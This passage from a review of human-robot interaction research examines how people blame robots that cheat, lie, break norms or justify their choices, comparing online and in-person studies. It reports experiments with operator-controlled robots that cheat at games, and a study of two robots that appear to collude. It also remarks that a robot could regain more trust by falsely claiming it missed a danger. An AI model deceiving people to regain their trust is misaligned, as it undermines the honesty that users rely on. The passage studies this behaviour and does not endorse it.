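Participants could not tell whether Robovie had lied or miscounted. Short, Hart and colleagues (2010) at Yale chose a game in which the difference is easier to tell. In *No Fair!!*, people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, an infant-like robot that a researcher secretly controlled. Nico played fairly with one group. With a second group, it falsely announced in three rounds that it had won. With a third, it made the same false claim in three rounds and also changed its hand to the winning gesture.

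Hart summarizes the results in the lecture slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. People took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed gesture for cheating. Those who saw the changed gesture were more engaged and attributed more agency to the robot, while players in the fair game were bored. Both kinds of cheating led people to rate the game as less fair and less honest, even though one looked like a malfunction. A low fairness rating therefore does not show that people thought the robot had cheated on purpose. This matters because people arrive at blame differently for intentional and unintentional acts.

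It is also a reason for caution about the Robovie experiment, in which the robot made a false announcement without any visible trick, yet some students still called it a liar. The stakes were higher in that experiment, and Robovie could defend its claim in conversation, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered.

Litoiu and colleagues (2015) then varied who benefited from the changed gesture. Their robot cheated to win, to lose, to tie when it was winning, or to tie when it was losing. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, according to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020). Litoiu and colleagues took this as evidence that humans have a "cheating detector", an evolved sensitivity to being exploited.

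There are at least two other explanations. People tend to attribute bad outcomes to some outside agent, so a player who loses a round may look for one in the robot. Or cheating may simply be one example of breaking a social norm, and any broken norm might make people think about the mind behind it. Yasuda and colleagues tested this last idea with 80 people, 20 in each of four groups, who played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot called NAO. A hidden operator controlled it. The first two times the robot lost between rounds 11 and 20, it did one of four things:

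- changed its gesture and claimed the win;
- swore and conceded the round;
- conceded the round but told the player "you still suck at this game";
- said that it needed to stretch its hand, and did so.

All three offenses provoked more visible emotion than the stretching did. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise.

The researchers also counted the words people spoke during the two special rounds, which made up about 7 percent of the game. People who saw the robot stretch spoke 6.5 percent of their words in those rounds, roughly what one would expect if nothing had happened. The share was 10.1 percent for swearing, 15.1 percent for insults and 35.5 percent for cheating, though the difference between cheating and insults was not quite significant (p = .061). The share varied widely among people the robot cheated, with a standard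 deviation of 36 percentage points, so some must have said most of their words in those two rounds while others said very few.

Yasuda and colleagues treat talking to the robot as a sign that people perceive it as an agent. But cheating also gives players something to dispute, since someone who has just seen a win become a loss has a reason to say "No, I won," whereas an insult from a robot that has conceded the round needs no answer. Unlike the categories in the Robovie study, a word count does not separate protest from friendly chatter.

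After the game, players described the robot in their own words. Two coders who did not know each player's group looked for signs that the player saw the robot as an agent, such as the comment "The robot is cute and full of tricks." These signs were more common in the cheating group than in the stretching group. The cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing or insult groups, though the paper presents cheating as special because of the difference from stretching. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between cheating and the other two offenses. Cheating was also the only offense that took a win away from the player, so these results don't rule out the explanation based on bad outcomes.

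The ratings give a clearer result. People judged the cheating robot less fair and less honest than the robot in each of the other three groups. One player complained of the "callousness" with which it had rigged the game, and said its "smug attitude" made this worse. That sounds like blame, but the researchers reported no blame rating that would show how many players felt the same way.

### A robot that steals, breaks things and makes noise

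*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo in which people competed in a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. For one group of participants, the robot broke four norms. It stole the participant's object instead of taking its own, deliberately damaged boxes marked "fragile" to reach an object, used part of the participant's turn to finish its own, and made a disruptive noise in a laboratory that participants knew other people were sharing. The other group played against a robot that did none of this.

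Lawrence classes the theft and the damage as violations of injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of, and the noise and the stolen time as violations of descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do. The distinction is not very sharp here, because most people would also disapprove of an opponent who kept playing into their turn.

Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception*, report that people who met the violations were well aware of them. They trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort than the group that met none. The team also recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly under stress, and found physical changes that fitted participants' answers. Because the study compared only these two groups, it cannot show which violation mattered most.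 Skin conductance and discomfort can also rise without anyone thinking the robot is at fault, for example after a loud noise.

In the more recent *Scammed by Robots* (2025), a participant plays with two robots that appear to collude. The researchers expected participants who saw the behavior as collusion to treat the robots as rivals with a goal of their own. Unlike studies with a single cheating robot, this one raises the question of how people divide blame between two machines that seem to have acted together.

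### Blame, accountability, agency and trust

People often cite these experiments together as evidence that humans blame robots, but the researchers measured different things.

| Experiment | What the robot did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Robovie (2012) | Misreported a score and denied the error | Objections and accusations; responsibility, accountability, trust and beliefs about the robot's mind |
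| Short and colleagues (2010) | Claimed false wins, with or without changing its gesture | Words spoken; perceived agency, fairness and honesty |
| Litoiu and colleagues (2015) | Cheated to win, lose or tie | Perceived agency |
| Yasuda and colleagues (2020) | Cheated, swore or insulted | Words spoken and facial expressions; perceived agency, fairness and honesty |
| Lawrence and colleagues (2023) | Stole, damaged boxes, took time and made noise | Awareness of the violations; trust, discomfort and enjoyment; heart rate and skin conductance |

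Only the Robovie interview came close to a blame question, although Kim and Hinds asked about blame after people had shared a task with a robot. People need to perceive agency in a robot before they can blame it, but they also perceive it in robots that have done nothing wrong. Trust is about what people expect the robot to do next. Someone may stop trusting a robot with a broken sensor without blaming it, or blame a robot for one lie and still rely on it to carry boxes. Ratings of fairness and honesty are closer to judgments of wrongness and opinions of the robot's character.

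### What live experiments can and cannot record

A vignette reader who thinks a robot is lying can only move a slider or type a comment. The students with Robovie could question it, show it their cards, offer a rematch, accuse it or go and find a human. The order of these responses shows how their judgment developed. A student who asks "Are you sure?" and later says "You're lying!" has moved from doubting the count to attributing an intention, and a single rating afterward would not record that change.

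Live sessions take a lot of work to record and code. The 40 Robovie sessions produced about 10 hours of video and 800 single-spaced pages of interview transcripts, and two groups of three researchers met frequently over three months to work out how to code them. The robot's arm also failed to rise properly for 34 percent of the students, so their conversations began with a failed handshake, though some shook the other arm instead.

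The extra work also keeps samples small. Gary, who worked in the same laboratory, had 24 people interact with Robovie for about half an hour each. The video experiments needed only one recorded session, which was shown to 80 people in one study and 240 in another. Of the 40 live participants, 65 percent held Robovie accountable, but the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about half to more than three quarters.

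The harm in these experiments was also minor, as it has to be in a laboratory. The largest loss was $20, and in rock-paper-scissors participants lost only a few rounds. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless discuss what their result could mean for robots that kill civilians, and the title of the news release mentions war. Someone whose relative had been killed would have much stronger reasons to look for a culprit, and could also blame commanders, manufacturers and governments. We can infer little about how that person would divide the blame from a student calling a scorekeeping robot a liar.

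None of the five experiments in the table gave a second group a written or filmed version of the same wrong. So 65 percent of people who only read about Robovie's miscount might also hold it accountable.

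## The same scenario online and in the laboratory

To find out whether people blame a robot in the room differently from one on a screen, researchers need to present the same scenario and ask the same questions in both formats. Two research projects did this, one with a robot that confessed to letting four people die and the other with a robot or a person answering a series of moral dilemmas. Both appeared to find that people judge a live robot differently, but the first project's evidence for a difference in blame is very weak, and the cause of the large difference in the second is unclear.

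### A robot that confesses

In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (2021), Lee, Ruijten and colleagues had a robot tell the mine train story as its own experience. The robot was a Nao, the model that cheated and swore in one of the rock-paper-scissors experiments. It gave its name, asked permission to tell a story, described the dilemma, and asked participants whether they would flip the switch. Then it said that it had not flipped the switch, and that one person had lived and four had died. The researchers chose this ending because they thought people would see inaction as the worse offense for a robot.

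About half of the participants heard a matter-of-fact ending, where the robot added only that the outcome would have been different if it had flipped the switch. The rest heard it say that it regretted not saving the miners and felt "guilty and ashamed". It also looked down, and its eyes glowed blue. The second ending is close to an apology. Neither ending contains a justification, because the robot never says why it left the switch alone.

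The researchers ran the scenario three times. Online, 108 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 106 Dutch people from a similar site, Prolific, watched the robot in four videos of 8 to 45 seconds each. In the laboratory, another 106 people, from the participant database of Eindhoven University of Technology, sat alone with the robot while experimenters controlled it from another room. Lee (2021) confirms that the laboratory dialogue was the same as the online dialogue in *Interactional Morality*, a dissertation that includes the same three studies.

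Afterward, participants rated how much blame and punishment the robot deserved for the four deaths, from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum). They also rated its agency (how well it could think and plan) and its patiency (how much it could feel). The guilty ending raised both ratings by similar amounts in all three samples.

| Sample | Agency, matter-of-fact robot | Agency, guilty robot | Patiency, matter-of-fact robot | Patiency, guilty robot |
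|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans online | 3.95 | 5.08 | 2.72 | 4.06 |
| Dutch online | 3.87 | 5.04 | 2.06 | 3.68 |
| Dutch laboratory | 3.80 | 5.02 | 2.20 | 3.79 |

The two Dutch samples differ by at most 0.14 points in each column. Watching a few short videos therefore gave almost the same results for perceived mind as meeting the robot.

### Blame and punishment online

On average, participants rated the robot higher for blame than for punishment, although the title of the paper suggests that people would sooner punish a robot than blame it. For the four deaths, Americans gave the robot 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment, and the Dutch online sample gave it 2.59 and 2.18. All four averages are below the middle of the scale. The standard deviations were about 2 points, so people disagreed a great deal.

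The reported American blame average of 3.13 may be wrong. Lee and colleagues also report averages of 3.01 for Americans who would have flipped the switch and 2.18 for those who would not. These two groups make up the whole American sample, so the overall average must fall between 2.18 and 3.01. The Dutch averages are therefore better evidence that online participants blamed the robot at least as much as they wanted it punished.

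The paper's title comes from a different analysis, in which Lee and colleagues used regressions to test whether participants who saw more agency or patiency in the robot also blamed or punished it more. The table gives the p-value for each regression as a whole.

| Sample | Does perceived mind predict blame? | Does perceived mind predict punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Americans online | p = .07 | p = .004 |
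| Dutch online | p = .30 | p = .049 |
| Dutch laboratory | p = .79 | p = .74 |

At the usual cutoff of .05, perceived mind predicted punishment in both online samples but did not predict blame in any of the three samples. Among the Americans, neither agency (p = .28) nor patiency (p = .083) reliably predicted punishment by itself. In the Dutch online sample, patiency predicted punishment (p = .008), as did the combination of agency and patiency (p = .027).

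The contrast between blame and punishment is not very firm even online. When Lee and colleagues added each participant's own choice about the switch to the American analysis, patiency predicted blame as well (p = .049), though the choice was a stronger predictor (p = .001). People who would have flipped the switch blamed the robot more for leaving it alone.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel, but their coefficients mostly run in the opposite direction. In the American analysis that included participants' own choices, people who attributed more feeling to the robot wanted it punished more (a coefficient of 0.76), and people who attributed more agency to it wanted it punished less (−0.65).

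In the Dutch online figures, the printed coefficient for patiency, 0.008, lies outside its confidence interval of 0.43 to 2.90, so it is probably a misprint for a number near 1.67, the middle of that interval. With that value, people who saw more feeling in the robot wanted more punishment unless they rated its agency above about 5.5 out of 7. The average agency rating was below that for both versions of the robot. The explanation from lack of feeling therefore does not fit the typical participant, though it may fit a minority who thought the robot was highly capable.

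### Did people in the laboratory refuse to blame the robot?

Lee and colleagues' regressions cannot show that people in the laboratory study were "neither willing to blame nor punish the robot", as their abstract states. The regression would find no link between perceived mind and blame if everyone in the laboratory had given the robot 6 out of 7 for blame, whether or not they thought it could feel. It would also find no link if everyone had given the robot a 1. A p-value of .79 is compatible with either case.

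The average blame rating in the laboratory would settle the matter, but neither the paper nor the dissertation gives it. There is indirect evidence that not all participants gave the lowest score. They rated their own emotions before and after meeting the robot, and those whose anger or disgust rose more also tended to blame it more (correlations of .26 and .35). The correlations with punishment were slightly higher, at .35 and .40. Ratings can only correlate with something if they vary, so some participants must have blamed the robot more than others. The average could still have been low, or it could have been higher than online.

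The same objection applies to the online half of the claim. A significant regression shows that punishment ratings varied with how much mind people saw in the robot, not that people were "willing" to punish it. The Dutch online participants' average punishment rating was 2.18, close to the bottom of the scale, and their regression was still significant. Lee and colleagues word the laboratory result more carefully in their conclusion, saying that they found no support for an effect of perceived emotions on the desire to punish or blame a robot in person.

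They do not report average blame separately for the guilty and the matter-of-fact robot in any sample, so their results also leave open whether a robot that expresses guilt gets less blame. The guilty ending clearly affected people in the laboratory in other ways. Participants felt closer to the guilty robot (2.83 against 2.17 on a scale of how far people include another in their sense of self), and their compassion rose more during the session (by 0.89 points against 0.32). But someone can feel sorry for a robot and still blame it, so these results don't show whether the guilty robot was blamed less.

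### Who would have flipped the switch

The formats differed most in what participants said they would do themselves, a question they answered before hearing what the robot had done. In the laboratory, 71 of 106 people (67 percent) said they would flip the switch, 25 said they would not, and 10 did not know. Online, 38 of 108 Americans (35 percent) and 27 of 106 Dutch participants (25 percent) said they would flip it.

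A gap of more than 40 percentage points between two Dutch samples is far too large to be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues do not explain it. The laboratory participants came from a technical university's database, so they may already have had different moral views. People may also answer differently when a robot asks them in person, or someone may have reversed the coding of the answers in one format. The laboratory figure is more typical, since about two thirds of the participants in the original vignette study thought a human was permitted to switch the train.

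Whatever the reason, the gap makes blame harder to compare. Most people in the laboratory disagreed with the robot's decision, whereas most people online agreed with it. Among the Americans, people who disagreed assigned more blame. If the same is true of Dutch participants, we should expect more blame in the laboratory simply because more people there disagreed. Lee and colleagues did not publish an average for the laboratory, but even if they had, a reader would need separate averages for people who agreed and people who disagreed before attributing any difference in blame to the robot's presence.

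### Significant in one format and not in the other

Leaving aside the claim about willingness, the regressions do not establish that perceived mind is linked to punishment online but not in person. The link was significant online and not in the laboratory, but a significant result and a non-significant one can come from effects that are nearly the same size. Inferring a difference between effects from a difference in significance is a common mistake, and *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) is named after it. In *the difference* (2005), a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman mentions having seen a leading political scientist and a psychologist both make this mistake within a couple of weeks.

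Suppose an online study finds that a robot's expression of guilt lowers blame by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.4. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study. The effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives p = .012, so the researchers call it significant. A laboratory study of the same size then finds that guilt lowers blame by 0.6 points, also with a standard error of 0.4. This effect is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, which gives p = .13, so they call it non-significant. The difference in significance does not show that guilt works online but not face to face.

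To test that conclusion, the researchers have to compare the two effects with each other, not with zero. The effects differ by 0.4 points. Because both estimates contain chance error, the standard error of the difference is larger than either estimate's own, at √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. The difference is therefore 0.7 standard errors from zero (p = .48). These results would be unsurprising if guilt had the same effect in both formats, and they are also compatible with a somewhat larger effect in the laboratory.

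The mistake can also occur when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a later post on the same blog, compares p = .005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with p = .2, which most would ignore. If these came from two identical experiments, the p-value for the difference between their results would be about .28.

Lee and colleagues do not report a test of the difference between formats, but their figures allow a rough one. In the Dutch online sample, the coefficient linking patiency to punishment was 2.64 standard errors from zero. In the laboratory it was about half a standard error from zero (p = .61), and the paper does not report its direction. Assuming the two standard errors were about equal, the p-value for the difference between the coefficients is about .13 if they have the same sign and about .03 if they have opposite signs. These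 figures therefore don't settle whether the formats differ for punishment. For blame, the same calculation gives a p-value of about .3 whatever the signs, which is no real evidence of a difference.

*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) compared responses to a robot online and in person, but measured perceived mind rather than blame. In the first online experiment, 77 people saw a picture of a Nao robot with a text that made it sound either more or less like something with a mind. In the second, about 60 people watched videos of it playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and poles, in either a sociable or an impersonal manner. (Another 170 people failed an attention check.) Both the text and the manner clearly affected how much mind people saw in the robot, with effect sizes of 0.76 and 0.82. Then 99 students in Uppsala read one of the texts and played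 the game with the robot in person, and neither the text nor the robot's manner had a reliable effect.

According to the paper's subtitle, framing and behavior influence mind perception "in Virtual but not Real-World Environments". Yet when Wallkötter and colleagues tested whether the effects differed between formats, neither difference was significant (p = .069 for framing and .107 for behavior), so the results suggest a difference but don't establish one. In the paper itself, they are more cautious, calling the explanation tentative and recommending a follow-up with more than 200 participants. The formats also differed in more than the robot's presence. The online experiments took about 5 minutes and the live one about 25, and the students in the live experiment played a game, while the online participants watched one.

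Their tentative explanation is that a person who meets a robot has many sources of information about it, so any single one counts for less. If so, a sentence about what a robot knew, which strongly affects blame in a vignette, might have little effect on someone watching the robot work. But the explanation can't hold for every kind of information. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the guilty ending changed perceived mind as much in the room as it did on video. A robot that lowers its head and says it is ashamed may be harder to overlook than a paragraph read before a game.

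### Ray's answers to moral dilemmas

The second project used an agent called Ray. For some participants Ray was a RoboThespian, a large humanoid robot with a projected face, and for others Ray was a young woman. Both gave the same scripted answers to seven prompts. Six prompts covered different areas of morality: care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity and liberty. The seventh was a non-moral prompt about how to drink coffee.

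Each participant heard either seven acceptable answers or seven bad ones. The bad answer about coffee was to sip it from the stirring spoon. When asked what comment to post under a disfigured girl's selfie, Ray said either "What a beauty!" or "What a beast!" Ray would either refuse or accept a chance to cheat on a job exam. If a human trafficker insisted that Ray buy a person, Ray would buy someone and either set them free or lock them away.

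Online, 402 people who roughly matched the American population in age, sex and politics watched videos in which an unseen narrator read the prompts to Ray. In the live version, 92 residents of a city in the southwestern United States read the prompts aloud to Ray from about eight feet away and could respond to the answers. A hidden operator controlled the robot and had a few stock replies to these responses, such as "I'm not sure. I would have to think about that." After each answer, participants in both formats rated how good or bad Ray's behavior was and how responsible Ray was for it, on 7-point scales.

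The goodness ratings were similar in the two formats. Online, the acceptable answers averaged between 5.2 and 6.0 in the six moral areas, and the bad ones between 2.1 and 3.8. People who met Ray made much the same distinction, except about loyalty. In the loyalty prompt, Ray hears people criticizing America and either tells them to shut up or tells them they may be right. Live participants rated the first answer 5.3 and the second 4.8, perhaps because many of them did not think agreeing with a critic was disloyal.

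The responsibility ratings differed sharply. The table gives the live averages and, for each format, the share of the variation in ratings that came from whether the answer was acceptable or bad, excluding variation that the other factors explained.

| Area | Live rating, acceptable answer | Live rating, bad answer | Variation explained, live | Variation explained, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.0 | 6.1 | 57% | 1.5% |
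| Fairness | 2.9 | 5.2 | 19% | 4.1% |
| Authority | 2.1 | 5.4 | 46% | 1.1% |
| Loyalty | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Purity | 2.0 | 4.5 | 24% | 4.2% |
| Liberty | 2.4 | 6.7 | 67% | 0.2% |
| Coffee (not moral) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

When people met Ray, bad answers brought much higher responsibility ratings in five of the six moral areas. Online, the quality of the answer made a statistically reliable difference only for fairness and purity, and both differences were small. The study does not report a direct test between formats, but the effect sizes for care, authority and liberty are so far apart that chance is not a plausible explanation.

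Participants may not all have understood "responsible" in the same way. Live participants rated Ray's responsibility at about 2 out of 7 for praising the girl in the selfie and about 6 for insulting her, although Ray had chosen the words in both cases. Those ratings make sense if people took "responsible" to mean "to blame", since nobody is to blame for a compliment. The researcher suggests that a live agent seems more real and immediate, which makes people more aware that it is responsible for what it does, but that alone should also have led live participants to hold Ray responsible for the good answers.

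Online participants seem to have read the question more neutrally, as asking whether the behavior was Ray's own doing, which is equally true of good and bad answers. The paper labels this rating "blame" in one table of live results and "responsibility" in another. Meeting Ray may have made people blame Ray more for the bad answers, or changed how they understood the question. A separate question about blame could have distinguished between these explanations.

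The researcher also names several differences between the studies besides the robot's presence:

- The online participants came from across the country, while the live ones came from a single community that the researcher describes as valuing "rugged individualism and personal responsibility".
- Live participants had an experimenter sitting at the table with them, for safety reasons, as they filled in their ratings.
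- They could talk to Ray as well as being in the same room, so the study cannot separate copresence from interaction.
- The robot was too large to move between sessions, so earlier participants met the robot and later ones met the woman, instead of being assigned at random.

The last problem affects comparisons between the robot and the human more than the result in the table. In both formats, the researcher did randomly assign people to the acceptable or the bad answers, so the order of the sessions cannot explain why live participants rated the two kinds of answer so differently.

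The live study found one clear difference between the robot and the woman, which was about cheating on the exam. People rated the robot's honest answer 6.3 for goodness and its dishonest answer 2.1, while they rated the woman's answers 4.9 and 4.4. The evidence for this difference is weaker because only 34 people met the woman, about half of whom heard each answer, and they all came in the later sessions. In the other areas, live participants judged the robot and the woman about equally good and about equally responsible.

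### What recent comparisons measure

More recent projects have also studied a robot both online and in person, but they measure things other than blame. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares people who repaired a real lamp, with spoken help from an AI system, to an earlier group who had used the same system online. The in-person group rated the system lower for trust and competence (4.87 against 5.74, p = .037). The groups did not differ significantly on helpfulness (p = .37), and the paper takes this as a sign that the system's value carried over to the physical task. That may be right, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two formats are equal.

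Banks (2024) found in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* that people's first judgments of a humanoid robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness tend to be correlated. When Banks repeated the study with a robot in the room, the pattern became unstable. People's judgment of a robot's mind may therefore be a weaker predictor of their judgment of its morals once they have met it. That would be consistent with the laboratory regressions of Lee and colleagues, but neither Banks nor Lee and colleagues tested whether it applies to blame.

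*Too good to be true* (2024) deals with something closer to blame, the bad intentions people suspect when a robot offers them a free gift. The researchers ran the study both online and in person because earlier findings conflicted on whether the two settings give the same results. On the path account, suspecting a bad intention is a step toward blame, but a person who turns down the gift has not yet been wronged.

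### Talking about a wrong and committing one

In the two projects that measured blame or responsibility both online and in person, the live robot only talks. The Nao tells people about an event in a coal mine, and Ray tells them what it would do about an exam or a trafficker. Nobody in the room loses anything, so the live participants heard something much like a vignette narrated by a robot. Comparing them with the online participants tests whether the narrator's physical presence matters, but not whether people blame a robot differently when they experience the wrong themselves.

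The distinction matters because people who hear a robot's story learn from it much of what a witness would have to work out. The students who played Robovie's scavenger hunt had to notice that the score was wrong and decide whether the robot was lying. People who listened to the Nao learned from the robot itself that four miners had died and that it had left the switch alone. They could consider whether that was a good decision, but they had no evidence of their own to check and could not change the outcome. They also had to accept, at least for the experiment, that the robot in front of them had once worked in a mine. Someone who doesn't believe the story may give a low blame rating because no miners actually died.

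Ray's answers are a partial exception. Saying "What a beast!" about a disfigured girl is offensive in itself, so live participants witnessed something close to a real violation, though the girl was fictional. This doesn't seem to explain why responsibility ratings rose so much for that answer, because they rose just as much when Ray said it would lock a person away, which was entirely hypothetical.

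When a robot makes a mistake, it is harder to keep the scenario the same in both formats, because people in the room, unlike online viewers, can change the event they are meant to judge. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) reports an online study in which people bet on whether a robot would succeed at a task. In one kind of trial, the robot makes a mistake but still succeeds in the end. The researchers point out that someone in the room who saw the robot pick up a stapler instead of a water bottle might stop it before it could correct itself, so what was a recovered mistake online would become a failure.

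Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a misdeed that is over before anyone can intervene. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes online studies of how a robot reacts to its own error, followed by a small in-person trial with the same robot. In the trial, a hidden operator made the robot bump into a table, after which it said nothing, responded without swearing, or swore. The researchers asked people how relatable the robot was and how uncomfortable they felt, and recorded whether they laughed. They did not measure blame, and a robot that bumps into a table hasn't wronged anyone. But the same procedure would work for a robot that announces the wrong score to a player who has just earned a prize.

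## Whether a robot's justifications work face to face

When a robot makes a player lose her prize, it can tell her why it did so, and she should blame it less if she accepts the reason. Large experiments suggest that such reasons reduce blame among observers, even those who disagree with the reasons. There is far less evidence about people who lose something because of a robot and hear its reason in person. Live experiments have mostly tested apologies, denials and explanations of errors, and they usually measure trust instead of blame.

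### Justifying a choice to someone who disagrees with it

When two norms conflict, a robot has to break one to uphold the other, and some people will think it put the wrong norm first. Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, tested whether justifications help in this situation. In three experiments with 3,596 participants in total, a justification reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than an explanation alone did, even when participants directly disagreed with what the robot had done.

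The scorekeeping robot could face such a conflict. Suppose it sees the player take two pieces from someone else's pile. It owes her an accurate count of the pieces she brings to the table, but it also shouldn't help her profit from cheating. It leaves the two pieces out of the count, so she misses the prize and demands to know why.

The robot could answer, "I left out the two pieces you took from the other player." She learns from this explanation that the undercount was deliberate. If the robot adds, "Counting them would have been unfair to him," it has given a justification, and she knows which norm it put first.

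A player who agrees that fairness matters more here has little reason to blame the robot. But if she thinks a scorekeeper should count whatever is on the table and leave accusations of cheating to the organizers, then on the path account the robot's reason should do little to lower her blame. Phillips and Malle conclude that people in this position blame the robot for the specific act but still appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The player could think the robot was wrong about the two pieces and still want it to keep score next week, since a robot that acts out of fairness to her opponent will probably do the same for her.

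A justification can therefore do much more to improve trust than to reduce blame. Researchers who ask only about trust may conclude that the justification worked even though people still think the robot was at fault.

A justification also contains more information than the explanation inside it. Some of its advantage could come from showing that the robot knows about norms, whichever one it names. If so, a robot could gain trust by using moral language unrelated to how it makes decisions.

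Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust violations due to error or choice*, report a less encouraging result for robots that defend a deliberate choice. Participants had a human or robotic partner that, after encountering a hazard, explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had prioritized the mission and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation, which is close to an excuse, restored trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. The second, which is close to a justification because the partner cites something it valued, restored trust only in the partner's ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

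This is consistent with Phillips and Malle, because a justification can restore more trust than a bare explanation without restoring all of it. Completing a mission quickly is a weaker moral reason than fairness, and a partner that puts speed ahead of safety may reveal priorities that people dislike. Someone who works with a robot also has more at stake in its choices than an observer does. Any of these differences could explain why the partner's reason did so little for its perceived integrity.

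The result also shows why a robot might benefit from lying. If it took a risk on purpose, it would regain more trust by claiming it had not seen the danger. People who suspect such lies may doubt honest excuses too.

### A rule announced in advance

Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, had a robot state the rule it acts by, both on video and in person. The robot was Ray, the large humanoid that answered moral dilemmas in an earlier project. Banks and Koban first asked 348 people online to explain the behavior of Ray or of a woman in the same role. They sorted the answers into five rules: do what helps yourself, what helps others, what is logical, what is good, or what is normal.

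In the next two studies, Ray told each participant one of these rules, with a short definition and two examples of it in practice. Ray then told seven stories about its own behavior, most of which mixed a moral violation with a good purpose. In one, it harmed someone to protect its friends. In another, it cheated at trivia to get even with a competitor who was cheating. In a third, it freed a child from a bully's trap and put the bully in it. After each story, participants rated how good Ray's response was and how responsible Ray was for it, on the same 7-point scales as in the earlier project.

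In the online study, 410 Americans watched the robot, Ray, on video. In the live study, students at a university in West Texas sat facing Ray in groups of up to six, with dividers between them. COVID-19 restrictions ended the live study after 76 people had taken part. About 15 people heard each rule, so the live study was likely to detect only a large effect.

The rule made little difference in either format. Online, it had no reliable overall effect on trust or on ratings of goodness (p = .103) or responsibility (p = .599). The one exception was the story about harming someone to protect friends, where goodness ratings varied with the rule (p = .002). Even there, follow-up tests found no reliable difference between any two rules. The live ratings of that story did not vary reliably with the rule, but their averages look much like the online ones.

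| Rule that Ray stated | Goodness of harming someone to protect friends, on video | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever helps myself | 4.29 | 4.07 |
| Whatever helps others | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| Whatever is logical | 4.30 | 4.14 |
| Whatever is good | 4.02 | 3.85 |
| Whatever is normal | 3.92 | 4.07 |

In both formats, people thought worst of the harm when Ray had claimed to do whatever helps others. The average rating across the other four rules was 0.83 points higher online and 0.67 points higher in person. The in-person estimate is very imprecise, but nothing in these figures suggests that being there in person changed how people used the rule.

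In the story about the bully, the live study found one effect that the online study had not. Students who heard Ray say that it does whatever is normal rated its responsibility at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.07 to 5.71 for the other four rules (p = .030). Banks and Koban suggest that a robot's appeal to normality works when the robot shares a setting and local norms with its listeners.

The evidence for this is weak. Banks and Koban tested responsibility in seven stories. If the rule had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be about 30 percent for seven unrelated ratings, though these ratings were correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat. Banks and Koban also assigned one rule to each session, not to each student. If every session was full, they ran only 13 sessions for five rules, and anything unusual about one session would affect up to six ratings at once.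 They say that, at worst, their significant results could be due to chance.

Banks and Koban asked participants to pick from a list the rule that best matched how Ray makes decisions. The other finding from the live sessions is that people who picked a different rule from the one Ray had stated wanted to stay farther away from it, averaging 2.51 on a six-step scale against 1.79 for the rest (p = .016). Banks and Koban suggest that people who are uneasy about technology resist a robot's account of itself and keep their distance from it.

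However, participants who picked a different rule were not necessarily rejecting the one Ray stated. They might have forgotten it, or decided from the stories that Ray did not live by it. Of the online participants, who answered this question right after hearing the rule, 66 percent chose the one Ray had stated. Only 51 percent of live participants did, but they answered after all seven stories, and that delay alone could explain the gap.

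Banks and Koban treat the link with distance as specific to the live robot, but this is again a comparison of a significant result with a non-significant one. The overall test for preferred distance (physical, relational and conversational) gave p = .042 in the room and p = .067 online, which are too similar to show that the robot's presence mattered.

Average goodness ratings differed more between formats than between most of the rules. People rated Ray's treatment of the bully 4.82 online and 3.76 in the room, and its cheating at trivia 3.80 online and 3.19 in the room. For harming someone to protect friends, the averages were almost equal, at 3.97 and 3.88. The robot's presence might have made people harsher about the first two stories, but the difference could easily come from age or local values. The online sample was roughly representative of the American population and had an average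 age of 46, while the live participants were students with an average age of 21.

### Why a general rule is not a justification

The small effects that Banks and Koban found do not show that justifications fail, because Ray's rule did not justify any particular act. A justification connects a norm to something the robot has done. "I do whatever is good" leaves the listener to make that connection, and it could fit almost any behavior. Ray also stated its rule before telling any of the stories, when participants had nothing to blame it for.

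A rule stated in advance can make things worse, since it gives listeners a standard to hold the robot to. If the scorekeeper says before the game that it always helps people, and then miscounts so that the player loses her prize, she can accuse it of hypocrisy as well as of miscounting. This may have happened when Ray claimed to help others and then described harming someone. A robot that waits until after the act to cite a norm can choose one that fits what it did.

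The stories also gave Ray a purpose, such as protecting its friends, and participants heard it whichever rule they had been told. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a general rule to a specific reason. To test the specific reason itself, Banks and Koban would have needed a group that heard about the harm but not the purpose.

### What robots have said after live failures

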